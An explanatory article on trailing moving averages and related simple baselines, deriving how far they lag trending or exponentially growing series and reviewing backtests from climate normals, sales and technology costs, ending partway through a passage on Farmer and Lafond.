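# Trailing moving averages as forecast baselines when series trend or break

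## What a trailing average predicts and what it is compared with

A trailing moving average is the mean of the last few observations of a series, used to predict what comes next. A shopkeeper who orders stock to match mean monthly sales over the past year is using one. Businesses rely on the method because it is easy to compute and explain, and statisticians use it as a baseline, a simple forecast against which to judge elaborate ones. It works well when a series fluctuates around a stable level, but badly when the series climbs, falls or changes its behaviour.

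Let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the observations so far and $N$ the window, the number of past values in the average. The forecast for $h$ periods ahead ($h$ is the forecast horizon) is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \frac{y_T + y_{T-1} + \dots + y_{T-N+1}}{N}$$

Suppose eight months of sales were 52, 47, 50, 55, 49, 46, 54 and 51. With a window of four, the forecast for month nine is (49 + 46 + 54 + 51)/4 = 50. Since $h$ does not appear on the right-hand side, the forecasts for months ten and eighteen are also 50, and the prediction is a flat line on a chart. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Moving Average*, the documentation for a widely used statistics package, gives the same rule, with a single value repeated in a forecast ten periods out. The line moves only when new data arrive. If month nine comes in at 58, the 49 drops out of the window and the forecast for every later month becomes 52.25. A plot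 of successive one-month-ahead forecasts therefore rises and falls later than the data and can make the method seem to follow turns, although each forecast was flat when the shopkeeper made it.

A longer window averages away more noise but reaches further into the past. In Macmillan's textbook chapter *Moving-Average and Smoothing Models*, a 15-year average of water levels in Lakes Michigan and Huron shows the slow cycles clearly but gives a poor short-term forecast, because it lags whenever the levels change direction. A three-year average follows the levels more closely but is more jagged.

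### Two other things with the same name

The centred moving average smooths past data. It averages the values on both sides of a date:

$$\frac{1}{2k+1}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} y_{t+j}$$

A centered moving average estimates the underlying trend at time $t$, as the textbook section *Moving averages* explains. It needs $k$ observations from after that time, which do not exist yet at the end of a series. Statistics Canada's *Statistical Methods Reference Documents* describe the agency's trend estimates for the latest months of retail sales as preliminary and subject to revision.

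An average that describes the past and one that forecasts can use the same arithmetic. In Macmillan's example of quarterly ridership on American light rail, the first four quarters average about 114,279 thousand passengers. As a description, this average applies to the midpoint of those quarters, $t = 2.5$, but as a forecast it applies to quarter five. The gap of two and a half quarters does no harm if ridership is level, but it makes the forecast lag if ridership is rising.

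The "moving average" in ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, a standard family of statistical forecasting models, is different from a trailing average. It models the current value as a constant plus a weighted sum of recent random shocks, $y_t = c + e_t + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q}$, where each $e$ is a forecast error. The formula does not average observed values, and the textbook section *Moving average models* warns readers not to confuse the two.

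### Baselines and the rivals

A baseline is a simple forecast that a more elaborate one must beat to be worth using. The review *Forecasting* (2020) includes naive methods such as the random walk forecast among the minimum comparisons for any new technique. Beating these methods is harder than it sounds. According to the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit*, Morlidge looked at forecasts across several businesses and found that half did no better than assuming no change.

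*4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting application, shows why a model should be compared with a baseline. The task was to predict next month's unemployment rate in a simulated economy. Cross-validation selected a gradient-boosting model (a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees), which explained 87 percent of the variation in 58 months of held-out data. But repeating the latest unemployment rate gave a typical error of 0.183, against 0.224 for the model. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the cautious reading is that the model did not improve on repeating the latest rate.

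The last-value forecast used for comparison is a trailing average with a window of one. Textbooks also call it the naive, no-change or random walk forecast. At the other extreme, the window covers the whole history. Exponential smoothing falls between these extremes because it uses every past value but gives older values less weight. It keeps a running level $L$, and each new level is $\alpha$ times the newest observation plus $1-\alpha$ times the previous level. Starting from the newest observation, the weights are therefore $\alpha$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on. When $\alpha$ is 1, the forecast is the last value, and when $\alpha$ is close to 0, the level hardly changes.

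These forecasts are all flat. Two other common baselines have a slope. The drift forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average change over the last $m$ periods for each step ahead. The intermediate values cancel when the changes are added, so the slope depends only on the newest observation and the one $m$ periods earlier. The course text *Introduction to Forecasting* uses the first and last observations in the series instead. For a fitted trend line, the forecaster fits a straight line $a + bt$ to all the observations by least squares and extends it. Applied to the eight months of sales, the six methods give the following results.

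| Forecast | Formula for $h$ periods ahead | Month 9 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing average, $N = 4$ | $(y_T + \dots + y_{T-N+1})/N$ | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Last value | $y_T$ | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Average of whole history | $(y_1 + \dots + y_T)/T$ | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha = 0.4$, starting at 52 | $L_T = \alpha y_T + (1-\alpha)L_{T-1}$ | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Drift, $m = 7$ | $y_T + h\,(y_T - y_{T-m})/m$ | 50.9 | 49.6 |
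| Fitted trend line | $a + b(T+h)$ | 51.0 | 52.1 |

The choice of method barely affects the forecast for month nine. By month eighteen, the drift forecast has fallen and the trend line has risen, although both use the same eight numbers. These data have no real slope, only noise, but a method that estimates a slope will get one from the noise and multiply it by the horizon.

### Measuring the error

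The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of the errors, which penalises a few large misses more than many small ones; its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the data. Bias is the mean error, and variance is the spread of the errors around that mean. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gives the identity that connects them:

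$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Errors of 3, 1, 4 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2.5, so their MSE is 2² + 2.5 = 6.5. More than half of the squared error comes from bias, because the forecasts are too low on average. Bias is easier to remove than random error. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* treats bias as avoidable in principle, while some random error will always remain.

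Relative error is a method's average error divided by a baseline's average error over the same dates. A value below 1 means the method has the smaller error. Nau compares one-step forecasts on a series of 99 observations that wanders in slow cycles. The last-value forecast has an RMSE of 121.8, and the average of the whole history has about the same, 121. Trailing averages of 3, 5, 9 and 19 terms have RMSEs of 104.2, 101.6, 104.0 and 118.0, and exponential smoothing with the best-fitting $\alpha$ of 0.30 has an RMSE of 98.4. The five-term average has a relative error of 0.83 against the last-value forecast. Other averages of three to nine terms do nearly as well, and Nau advises against choosing between them on such small differences.

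Current benchmarks for AI forecasters also use repeating the last value as a baseline. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of what follows an intervention, uses percentage improvement over this baseline as its main score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5 percent, meaning its error was 0.275 times the baseline's. On scenarios unlike those in the history, plain linear regression scored –7 percent, which is worse than the baseline.

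Ratios have a technical weakness. If the baseline happens to be almost exactly right on some date, dividing by its error there produces an enormous number, and *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that ratios of individual errors have no defined mean and infinite variance. The paper's remedy is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Its denominator is the average absolute change from one period to the next in the data available when the forecaster made the forecast:

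$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean of } |e|}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-1}|}$$

Monthly sales in the example changed by 4.7 on average, so an error of 3 gives a ratio of 0.64. Scaling does not correct for a badly chosen baseline, however. On a steeply rising series, almost any upward-sloping forecast will beat the last value, so a low ratio is weak evidence of skill.

### Which forecast suits which series

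The first case is a stable level plus noise, $y_t = \mu + \varepsilon_t$, where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent shocks with variance $\sigma^2$. Every past value is equally informative about $\mu$, so the best simple forecast averages all of them. An average of $N$ values has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1 + 1/N)$ at every horizon. The last-value forecast has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$ because it includes all the noise in the latest observation. Averaging four values reduces this to $1.25\sigma^2$, and averaging a hundred reduces it to $1.01\sigma^2$. Since most of the reduction comes from the first few values, a moderate window is reasonable even for a series that seems stable. It adds little error and limits the damage if the level shifts.

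In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus a fresh shock, $y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, so the series has no level to return to. Earlier values add no information about the future beyond what is in the latest one, and *Low-hanging fruit* accordingly gives the last-value forecast as optimal. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) adds that any method that appears to beat this forecast on a random walk does so by chance.

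The cost of averaging here is exact. The one-step error of the last-value forecast is just the new shock $\varepsilon_{T+1}$, with variance $\sigma^2$. An $N$-period average also misses part of each recent shock, since only some of the values in its window came after that shock:

$$y_{T+1} - \hat y_{T+1} = \varepsilon_{T+1} + \frac{N-1}{N}\varepsilon_T + \frac{N-2}{N}\varepsilon_{T-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\varepsilon_{T-N+2}$$

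The shocks are independent, so the expected squared error is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The squares of 1 to $N-1$ add up to $(N-1)N(2N-1)/6$. Dividing by $N^2$ and adding the 1 for the new shock gives the ratio to the last-value forecast:

$$1 + \frac{(N-1)(2N-1)}{6N}$$

On a random walk, the mean squared error of a four-period average is 1.875 times that of the last-value forecast one period ahead. For a twelve-period average, the ratio is about 4.5. The relative difference shrinks at longer horizons because both forecasts face the same unknown future shocks. Ten periods ahead, the four-period average's mean squared error is only about 9 percent higher. The average's errors also have a mean of zero, so including older data adds variance but no bias.

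Many real series combine a wandering level with noise. John Muth showed in 1960 that exponential smoothing is optimal for such a series, $y_t = x_t + \text{noise}$, when the hidden level $x_t$ follows a random walk and the noise is independent. The best estimate of today's level is then also the best forecast for every future date, so the optimal forecast is a flat line. Milton Friedman had assumed, with only an informal justification, that consumers predict their income by exponential smoothing, and Muth worked backwards to find a process for which that rule would be optimal. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, points out that Wold's 1938 thesis already contained Muth's result as a special case.

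Muth's formula also fixes the weight. If $q$ is the variance of the level's steps divided by the variance of the noise, then

$$\alpha = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* works through a case in which the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise a standard deviation of 5. Then $q = 0.04$ and $\alpha \approx 0.18$, so the forecaster should treat about a fifth of each forecast error as a lasting change. Exponential smoothing with this $\alpha$ is optimal here, and its expected squared error one step ahead is 30.5. The figure is 51 for the last-value forecast and 31.3 for a trailing average with the best window, nine periods. The trailing average's expected squared error is therefore less than 3 percent above the minimum, even on the process for which exponential smoothing is optimal. However, *Conditions for the optimality of exponential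 smoothing forecast procedures* (1978) showed that the standard smoothing procedures minimise squared error only for a limited subclass of ARIMA processes.

Flat forecasts are biased when a series has a trend. If the series gains $b$ each period, a forecast $h$ periods ahead that repeats the last value falls short by $bh$ on average, and a longer window falls further short because its data are older. Nau notes that a trend favours short windows however noisy the series is, and that adding a constant for growth corrects the forecast if the trend is steady. The best sloping baseline depends on the noise. When observations scatter around a fixed line, the fitted trend line is best, since the drift forecast would carry the latest deviation forward in full. The drift forecast is better if shocks are permanent and the series is a random walk with drift, because the series then does not tend to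 return to the old line.

Measures of AI progress are hard to forecast with simple baselines because most of them trend, often exponentially, and their growth rates have also changed. Flat baselines lag behind the trend, and sloping ones depend heavily on the past period used to estimate the slope. More elaborate methods do not reliably solve this problem. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three large pretrained forecasting models and found that all of them under-reacted to exponential growth.

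## How far the forecast lags a steady trend

On a steadily rising series, a trailing average forecasts too low, and the error depends only on the slope, the window length and the forecast horizon. Suppose sales rise by exactly 2 a month and the last four values are 40, 42, 44 and 46. Their average is 43, but next month's value is 48, so the forecast is 5 too low. The average of evenly spaced points on a line equals the line's value at the middle of the window, which here is one and a half months before the latest observation. The forecast is for one month after that observation, so it misses two and a half months of growth, which at 2 a month is 5.

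For a line $y_t = a + bt$, the values in the window are $0, 1, \dots, N-1$ periods old, so their mean age is $(N-1)/2$. The forecast is $a + b\left(T - \frac{N-1}{2}\right)$, and the error $h$ periods ahead is

$$y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h} = b\left(h + \frac{N-1}{2}\right)$$

This lag bias equals $b(N+1)/2$ one period ahead. The forecast is too low when the series rises ($b$ is positive) and too high by the same amount when it falls at the same rate. Each extra observation in the window adds half a period of lag, and each extra period of horizon adds a full period. Ten months ahead, the sales forecast misses by 2 × (10 + 1.5) = 23. The last-value forecast would miss by 20, so averaging adds only 3.

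The lag can be large in official climate statistics. Meteorologists compare the weather with "normals", which under World Meteorological Organization rules are 30-year averages. The temperature normal for December 2024, for example, is the mean of the Decembers from 1991 to 2020 (Proietti and Giovannelli, 2025, *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies*). The midpoint of those years is 18.5 years before December 2024, so if temperatures rise by 0.02 °C a year, the normal is 0.37 °C too cold. Proietti and Giovannelli prove that an equally weighted trailing average is the best least-squares estimate of the current normal when the underlying level is constant, but not when it follows a linear trend. A centred average is still the best estimate under a linear trend, because the newer values on one side of the date offset the older values on the other.

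The formula holds once the trend has filled the whole window. University of Texas teaching notes illustrate this with a simulated series that is flat, climbs for a while and then goes flat again, so the plotted averages do not match the equations. (The notes measure bias as forecast minus actual, the reverse of the sign used here.) If a series climbs by 1 per period for ten periods, a five-period average reaches its full one-step lag of 3 halfway up. A 20-period average would have a lag of 10.5 on an endless climb, but here its error peaks at 7.75 because the window still contains flat values when the climb stops. The 20-period average then keeps rising for almost 20 periods after the series has levelled off.

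### Exponential smoothing has the same lag

Exponential smoothing raises its level by $\alpha$ times the latest forecast error. On a line that gains $b$ each period, the level eventually gains $b$ each period too, which requires $\alpha e = b$. The one-step error therefore settles at

$$e = \frac{b}{\alpha}$$

and for $h$ periods ahead it is $b(h - 1 + 1/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the forecast for next month is short by five months of growth.

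The one-step lags of the two methods are equal when $1/\alpha = (N+1)/2$, that is, when $\alpha = 2/(N+1)$. In Nau's example, a nine-period average matches a weight of 0.2. The University of Texas' *Forecasting Theory* derives the same rule by matching the noise in the two estimates instead of their lags. If the observations carry independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the smoothed level is $\sigma^2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, and setting $\alpha = 2/(N+1)$ gives $\sigma^2/N$, the variance of the trailing average. With this $\alpha$, the two methods therefore have the same expected squared error on a straight line with independent noise.

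Exponential smoothing and the trailing average treat unusual values differently. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the newest observation has a weight of 0.2, compared with 0.11 in a nine-period average, so an unusual value moves the smoothed forecast more when it arrives. In the trailing average, the same value keeps its full weight for nine periods and then drops out at once, which moves the forecast a second time. Nau considers this sudden exit the worse fault overall.

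No choice of positive weights on past values removes the lag. The forecast equals the line's value at the weighted mean age of the data, and that age is zero only if all the weight is on the latest observation. To average and still keep up with the line, a forecaster has to give some old values negative weights or add an estimate of growth, which amounts to forecasting the trend as well as the level.

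### Noise against lag

If lag were the only concern, a window of one would always be best on a trending series. Averaging pays because observations scatter around the line. Let $y_t = a + bt + \varepsilon_t$, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. One step ahead, the expected squared error is the one for a stable level plus the squared lag bias:

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{N}\right) + b^2\left(\frac{N+1}{2}\right)^2$$

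As the window grows, the noise left in the average, $\sigma^2/N$, shrinks, while the squared bias rises roughly with the square of the window. To find the minimum, treat $N$ as continuous and set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{N^2} + \frac{b^2(N+1)}{2} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N^2(N+1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

Suppose the series rises each period by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, so $b/\sigma = 0.1$. The right-hand side is then 200, and the solution is about 5.5. Among whole numbers, a window of 6 is slightly better than a window of 5. The table gives the components in units of $\sigma^2$.

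| Window $N$ | Noise left in the average | Squared lag bias | Total, including noise in the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.51 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 2.60 |

A trend this weak takes ten periods to climb by one standard deviation of the noise, and few people would notice it on a chart of half a year of monthly data. It still limits the best window to six months. With a window longer than 18 months, the average does worse than repeating the last value. At 24 months, the noise left in the average is negligible, but the lag bias is larger than the unavoidable noise in the next observation.

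Any window from four to eight has an expected squared error within 3 percent of the minimum. The best window changes slowly with the slope, roughly as the two-thirds power of $\sigma/b$. If the trend is a tenth as steep, with $b/\sigma = 0.01$, the best window is about 27, only five times as long.

When a trend is steep enough, even the shortest average gives a worse forecast than the last value. The last-value forecast has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2 + b^2$, and a two-period average has $1.5\sigma^2 + 2.25b^2$. The last value has the smaller error when $1.25b^2$ exceeds $0.5\sigma^2$, which happens once the gain per period, $b$, is greater than about 0.63 times the noise standard deviation, $\sigma$.

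Choosing a window this way requires an estimate of the slope, which a forecaster could instead use to add the missing growth to the forecast. That correction needs a more precise estimate than the choice of window does. Because the minimum is flat, a rough guess at $b/\sigma$ is enough to choose a window. The correction multiplies any error in the estimated slope by the full lag, $h + (N-1)/2$, and with a few noisy observations it can add more error than it removes. Shortening the window is therefore the cautious option when the slope is uncertain, but it only reduces the bias. The part due to the horizon, $bh$, remains whatever the window.

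### Longer horizons call for shorter windows

For a forecast $h$ periods ahead, the same minimisation gives

$$N^2(N + 2h - 1) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

so the best window shrinks as the horizon lengthens. This is easy to get backwards, since it seems natural to base a forecast of the distant future on a long stretch of the past. Court (1968), in *Climatic Normals as Predictors*, began with exactly that conjecture. He took long weather records, computed the mean of the preceding $k$ years for every $k$ up to 50, and measured how far each mean fell from the value one to ten years later. The best window was usually one year *shorter* for each extra year ahead. For January temperatures at Dodge City, Kansas, it fell from 40 years for a forecast one year ahead to 31 years for a forecast ten years ahead.

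A steady trend explains why the best window gets shorter as the forecast reaches further ahead, but not why it shortens as much as it does. If the best window is 40 years for a forecast one year ahead, the formula gives about 35 for ten years ahead. Court's explanation was that each record has a typical span over which the climate is roughly homogeneous, and that the window and the horizon together have to fit inside it. His best windows also varied erratically, from under 10 years to over 50, and a single added year of data could change them drastically. For predicting the next year, averages of 10 or 15 years did about as well as longer ones. He concluded that normals should cover no more than 15 years instead of 30.

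In *Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* (2007), Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues derived the trade-off for a linear trend. They measured the error against the underlying trend line, which leaves out the noise in the future observation but does not change the best window. For a trend of $0.1\sigma$ a year, the best window for estimating the present normal is 6.2 years, with a squared error of $0.23\sigma^2$. The best window for projecting the normal ten years ahead is 3.0 years, with a squared error of $1.54\sigma^2$. A 30-year average has a squared error of $2.14\sigma^2$ at the end of the window and $6.04\sigma^2$ ten years later. Livezey and colleagues took $0.25\sigma^2$ as the largest acceptable error, so at this slope no trailing average is acceptable for a ten-year projection. The conventional 30-year window is close to the best choice only for very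 weak trends, around $0.01\sigma$ a year.

Their calculation also covers noise that persists from one year to the next, which averages out more slowly and so favours a longer window. The effect is modest. A correlation of 0.5 between successive years lengthens the best window for the present normal from 6.2 years to 7.6. The slope of the trend matters much more. The US Climate Prediction Center used fixed windows of 10 years for temperature and 15 for precipitation, which Livezey and colleagues calculated suit trends of about $0.05\sigma$ and $0.03\sigma$ a year. A fixed window loses accuracy where the local trend is much stronger or weaker.

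Backtests on sea temperatures, where the true trend is unknown, agree fairly well with the theory. Meagher and Jewson (2006), in *Year-ahead Prediction of Hurricane Season Sea Surface Temperature in the Tropical Atlantic*, forecast each year's temperature from trailing averages of different lengths. In the Gulf of Mexico the best window was 12 years, and the RMSE rose roughly linearly for longer windows. The formula implies this shape because, with a long window, the noise has mostly averaged out and each added year raises the RMSE by about $b/2$. When Meagher and Jewson split the error into bias and spread, bias added much to the error only at long windows.

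Laepple, Jewson and colleagues, in *Five year prediction of Sea Surface Temperature in the Tropical Atlantic*, extended the test to five years ahead, using forecast periods from 1911–1915 to 2001–2005. The best window fell from 11 years at one year ahead to 7 at five years ahead. If a steady trend made 11 years best at one year ahead, the formula would give 9 at five years ahead, so the observed drop is again somewhat larger than predicted. The trailing average had a smaller error over the five years than a fitted trend line, even with the line fitted to 24 years of data, its best window. Laepple and colleagues caution that the record mixes warming and cooling periods, and that methods that ignore the trend may do worse if rapid warming continues.

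### Exponential growth

A series that grows exponentially gains more each period, so the error of a trailing average grows with it. The error as a share of the actual value stays constant. If the series multiplies by $g$ each period, the value $j$ periods before the latest one is $g^{-j}$ times as large. Averaging $N$ such values and dividing by the actual value $h$ periods ahead gives

$$\frac{\hat y_{T+h}}{y_{T+h}} = g^{-h}\,\frac{1 - g^{-N}}{N(1 - 1/g)}$$

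If a series doubles every four months, its monthly growth factor is $g = 2^{1/4} \approx 1.189$. Over a 12-month window ($N = 12$), the series multiplies by eight, so $1 - g^{-N} = 0.875$ and $N(1 - 1/g) \approx 1.909$. Dividing the first by the second shows that the average is 45.8 percent of the latest value. By the next month the series has grown again, so the forecast is only about 39 percent of the actual value.

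Forecasters often take logarithms of such a series because exponential growth then becomes a straight line, which is easier to model. But a trailing average of the logarithms is still flat and still lags. The lag formula applies with $b = \log g$, and converting back from logarithms gives a forecast of $g^{-(h + (N-1)/2)}$ times the actual value. In the example that is $2^{-6.5/4}$, or about 32 percent. This is lower than the forecast from the raw average because averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean, which is never larger than the ordinary mean of the same numbers. The largest and most recent values contribute more to the raw average, so it matches the level of the series 5.5 months before the forecast date, while the average of logarithms matches the level 6.5 months before.

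| Forecast as a share of the actual value | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 84% | 35% | 12.5% |
| 3-month average | 71% | 30% | 11% |
| 12-month average | 39% | 16% | 5.7% |
| 12-month average of logarithms | 32% | 14% | 4.8% |

When growth is slow, averaging the raw values gives nearly the same forecast as averaging their logarithms. At 2 percent growth a month, a 12-month average gives 88 percent of the next month's value either way. The forecast still lags by 12 percent, which is more than many forecasters would accept.

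If the noise is proportional to the level, the trade-off from the straight-line case also applies to the logarithms of the series. A series that doubles every four months has a slope of 0.173 a month in natural logarithms. By the $0.63\sigma$ threshold, a two-month average of logarithms beats the last value only if the noise has a standard deviation above 0.27, so that a typical month's figure is off the growth curve by about 30 percent. For a 12-month window to be the best choice, a typical month's figure would have to be off by a factor of about 200. Few measurements are that noisy, so a 12-month average is almost certainly too long for a series growing this quickly.

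### Recognising the lag in a record of forecasts

A small data set in the engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, illustrates the fault. A computer manufacturer's pre-tax income rises from $46.2 million in 1985 to $50.8 million in 1994, and the handbook compares each year with the ten-year mean of $48.676 million. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, apart from rounding, so the average error doesn't reveal the trend. The trend shows in the order of the errors, since the first four are negative and the last six are positive.

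The problem is easier to see in year-by-year forecasts. Each forecast in the table is a trailing average of the same incomes over the previous three years.

| Year | Actual income ($ millions) | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 48.31 | 46.99 | +1.32 |
| 1989 | 48.76 | 47.71 | +1.05 |
| 1990 | 49.16 | 48.30 | +0.87 |
| 1991 | 49.55 | 48.74 | +0.80 |
| 1992 | 48.92 | 49.16 | –0.24 |
| 1993 | 50.32 | 49.21 | +1.11 |
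| 1994 | 50.77 | 49.59 | +1.18 |

Six of the seven errors are positive, and the exception is the only year income fell. A line fitted to all ten years has a slope of 0.45, so the formula gives a lag bias of 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, close to the mean error of 0.87. Bias accounts for about three quarters of the mean squared error. Using the previous year's income as the forecast would have cut the RMSE from 0.99 to 0.69.

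Income also set a new record in six of those seven years, and the trailing average predicted none of them. An average is never larger than the largest value in it, so on a rising series the forecast stays at or below the latest record at every horizon. If a forecast of a growing quantity is below a level the quantity has already passed, and the forecaster has no reason to expect a decline, an averaging lag is the first thing to check.

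The signs of the errors are weaker evidence of a trend when the window is short. With a slope of $0.1\sigma$ and normally distributed noise, a six-period average produces positive errors about 63 percent of the time, which is hard to tell from chance in a short record. A 24-period average, which gives a smoother forecast line, produces them about 89 percent of the time.

Autocorrelation, the correlation between successive errors, is another common diagnostic, but it can miss a perfectly steady trend. The usual calculation subtracts the mean error first, which removes a constant lag bias. If the noise is independent, the remaining errors have almost no correlation from one period to the next. Autocorrelation becomes useful when the slope varies, because the lag bias then changes slowly and neighbouring errors share it. In Nau's series of slow cycles, a 19-term average trails the turning points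 by ten periods, and its errors have strong positive autocorrelation, with long runs of one sign. The mean error and the autocorrelation are therefore both worth checking.

Both checks take little effort, but somebody has to run them. *Further Notes on Lagging Forecasts* (Gardner, 1985) describes a company that forecast demand every quarter for more than 500,000 inventory items. Its method was meant to follow trends, but its formula for the one-step forecast left out the slope. Most of the items had trends, so their forecasts lagged. The company used the faulty formula for several years, apparently without noticing, because it had no formal system for monitoring forecast errors.

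## Forecasting the trend as well as the level

The drift forecast, which extends the latest value by the average of the last $m$ changes, has no lag on a steady trend. In the sales series 40, 42, 44, 46, every change is 2, so the forecast is 48 for next month and 66 for ten months ahead. Both are correct, whereas a four-month trailing average was too low by 5 and 23. On a steady line, $m$ can be any size because old changes are as informative as new ones.

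For exponential growth, the forecaster does the same with logarithms. A quantity that doubles every four months has a constant log growth rate of 0.173 a month, so the drift forecast multiplies the latest value by 1.19 for each month ahead, whether $m$ is 3 or 12. Averaging log growth rates is also safer than averaging percentages. A series that rises 50 percent and then falls 50 percent loses a quarter of its value, but its average percentage change is zero. Its log growth rates, 0.405 and –0.693, average –0.144, which gives the correct loss over two periods.

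### Two endpoints or a fitted slope

Suppose a firm's orders over eight months were 20, 24, 25, 29, 30, 34, 38 and 39. The last five changes are 4, 1, 4, 4 and 1, which average 2.8. The same number comes from the third and eighth months alone, (39 – 25)/5, because the values in between cancel:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(y_{T-j} - y_{T-j-1}\right) = \frac{y_T - y_{T-m}}{m}$$

Orders in month five could have been 10 or 50 without changing the forecast. But the latest value counts twice, because it is used for both the starting level and the slope. If month eight had come in at 42 instead of 39, the forecast for ten months later would have risen from 67 to 76. In general, a change in the latest value changes the forecast by $1 + h/m$ times as much, which is three times here.

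A least-squares line through the same $m+1$ values gives a slope that uses all of them. The slope is a weighted average of the changes, with the weight on the $j$-th change proportional to $j(m+1-j)$. For five changes the weights are 5/35, 8/35, 9/35, 8/35 and 5/35, so the middle changes count most. The fitted slope of the orders series is 2.89. Because the weights are symmetrical, the average age of the changes is the same as in the drift forecast, so the fitted slope is no more up to date than the drift forecast's slope when growth is steadily rising or falling.

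If the series is a random walk with drift, weighting the changes equally gives the most precise slope. The fitted slope then has 6 percent more variance with five changes, and never more than 20 percent more, however long the window. If the observations instead scatter independently around a line, the fitted slope has 29 percent less variance than the equally weighted one with five changes and 58 percent less with eleven. A forecaster who does not know which kind of noise is present therefore risks little by adding a fitted slope to the latest value.

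The choice also matters when progress comes in bursts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million product records for electronic components to track the best available values of 29 capabilities, such as memory clock speed. It counted a year as an advance when the best value improved by at least about 26 percent. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the total logarithmic gain, compared with the third that even growth would give. This figure overstates how uneven progress is in general, because every window was chosen to start with a large gain, but 77.8 percent of the episodes of advance also lasted only one year.

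Suppose a capability doubles in one step every third year and does not change in between. A window of four yearly changes contains either one step or two, so the drift forecast implies a doubling every four years or every two years, depending on when the forecaster makes it. The fitted slope varies much less, between a doubling every 3.3 years and one every 2.5. The drift forecast would get the rate right every time with a window of exactly three years, but real bursts do not come at regular intervals.

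### The lag returns when growth speeds up or slows down

The drift forecast removes the lag in the level by assuming that future growth will equal average past growth. If growth itself has a trend, that average is out of date in the same way that the average level was. Let the log growth rate rise by $c$ each period and let $g$ be its latest value. The $m$ rates in the window have a mean age of $(m-1)/2$, so they average $g - c(m-1)/2$. The next $h$ rates will average $g + c(h+1)/2$. The difference between the two averages is $c(h+m)/2$, and it accumulates over $h$ periods:

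$$y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h} = \frac{c\,h\,(h+m)}{2}$$

If yearly log growth rates are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, their average is 0.14, so the drift forecast adds 0.70 to the logarithm over the next five years. If the acceleration continues, the actual rates will be 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28, which add up to 1.20. The forecast of the logarithm is then too low by 0.50, which matches the formula with $c = 0.02$, and the forecast of the level is 61 percent of the actual value. The table shows the same calculation for other windows and horizons.

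| Forecast as a share of the actual value, $c = 0.02$ | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest growth rate only, $m = 1$ | 98% | 74% | 33% |
| $m = 5$ | 94% | 61% | 22% |
| $m = 10$ | 90% | 47% | 14% |

A shorter window helps, but using only the latest growth rate still leaves most of the ten-year error. The lag bias of a flat forecast grows in proportion to the horizon, while the bias from extrapolating a growth rate grows roughly with the square of the horizon.

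When growth slows, $c$ is negative and the forecast is too high. If the last five rates were 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.20, and the rates kept falling at the same pace, the forecast would add 1.20 over the next five years while the series gained only 0.70. The forecast would then be 65 percent above the actual value. A sudden change in growth rate produces a different pattern of errors, because the old rates eventually leave the window.

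A forecaster could estimate $c$ and add the acceleration too, but the estimate is usually too noisy. If each year's growth rate includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two rates five years apart, divided by five, has a standard deviation of 0.042. That is twice the acceleration in the example, and the ten-year forecast would multiply any error in the estimated acceleration by more than fifty.

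### Backtests on the costs of technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well the drift forecast works on real trends. They started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and its generalisation that the costs of many technologies fall exponentially. Forecasters usually apply such a law by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost. Farmer and Lafond instead modelled the logarithm as a random walk with drift, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$, where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a permanent shock with standard deviation $K$. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the straight line on average, especially at short horizons.

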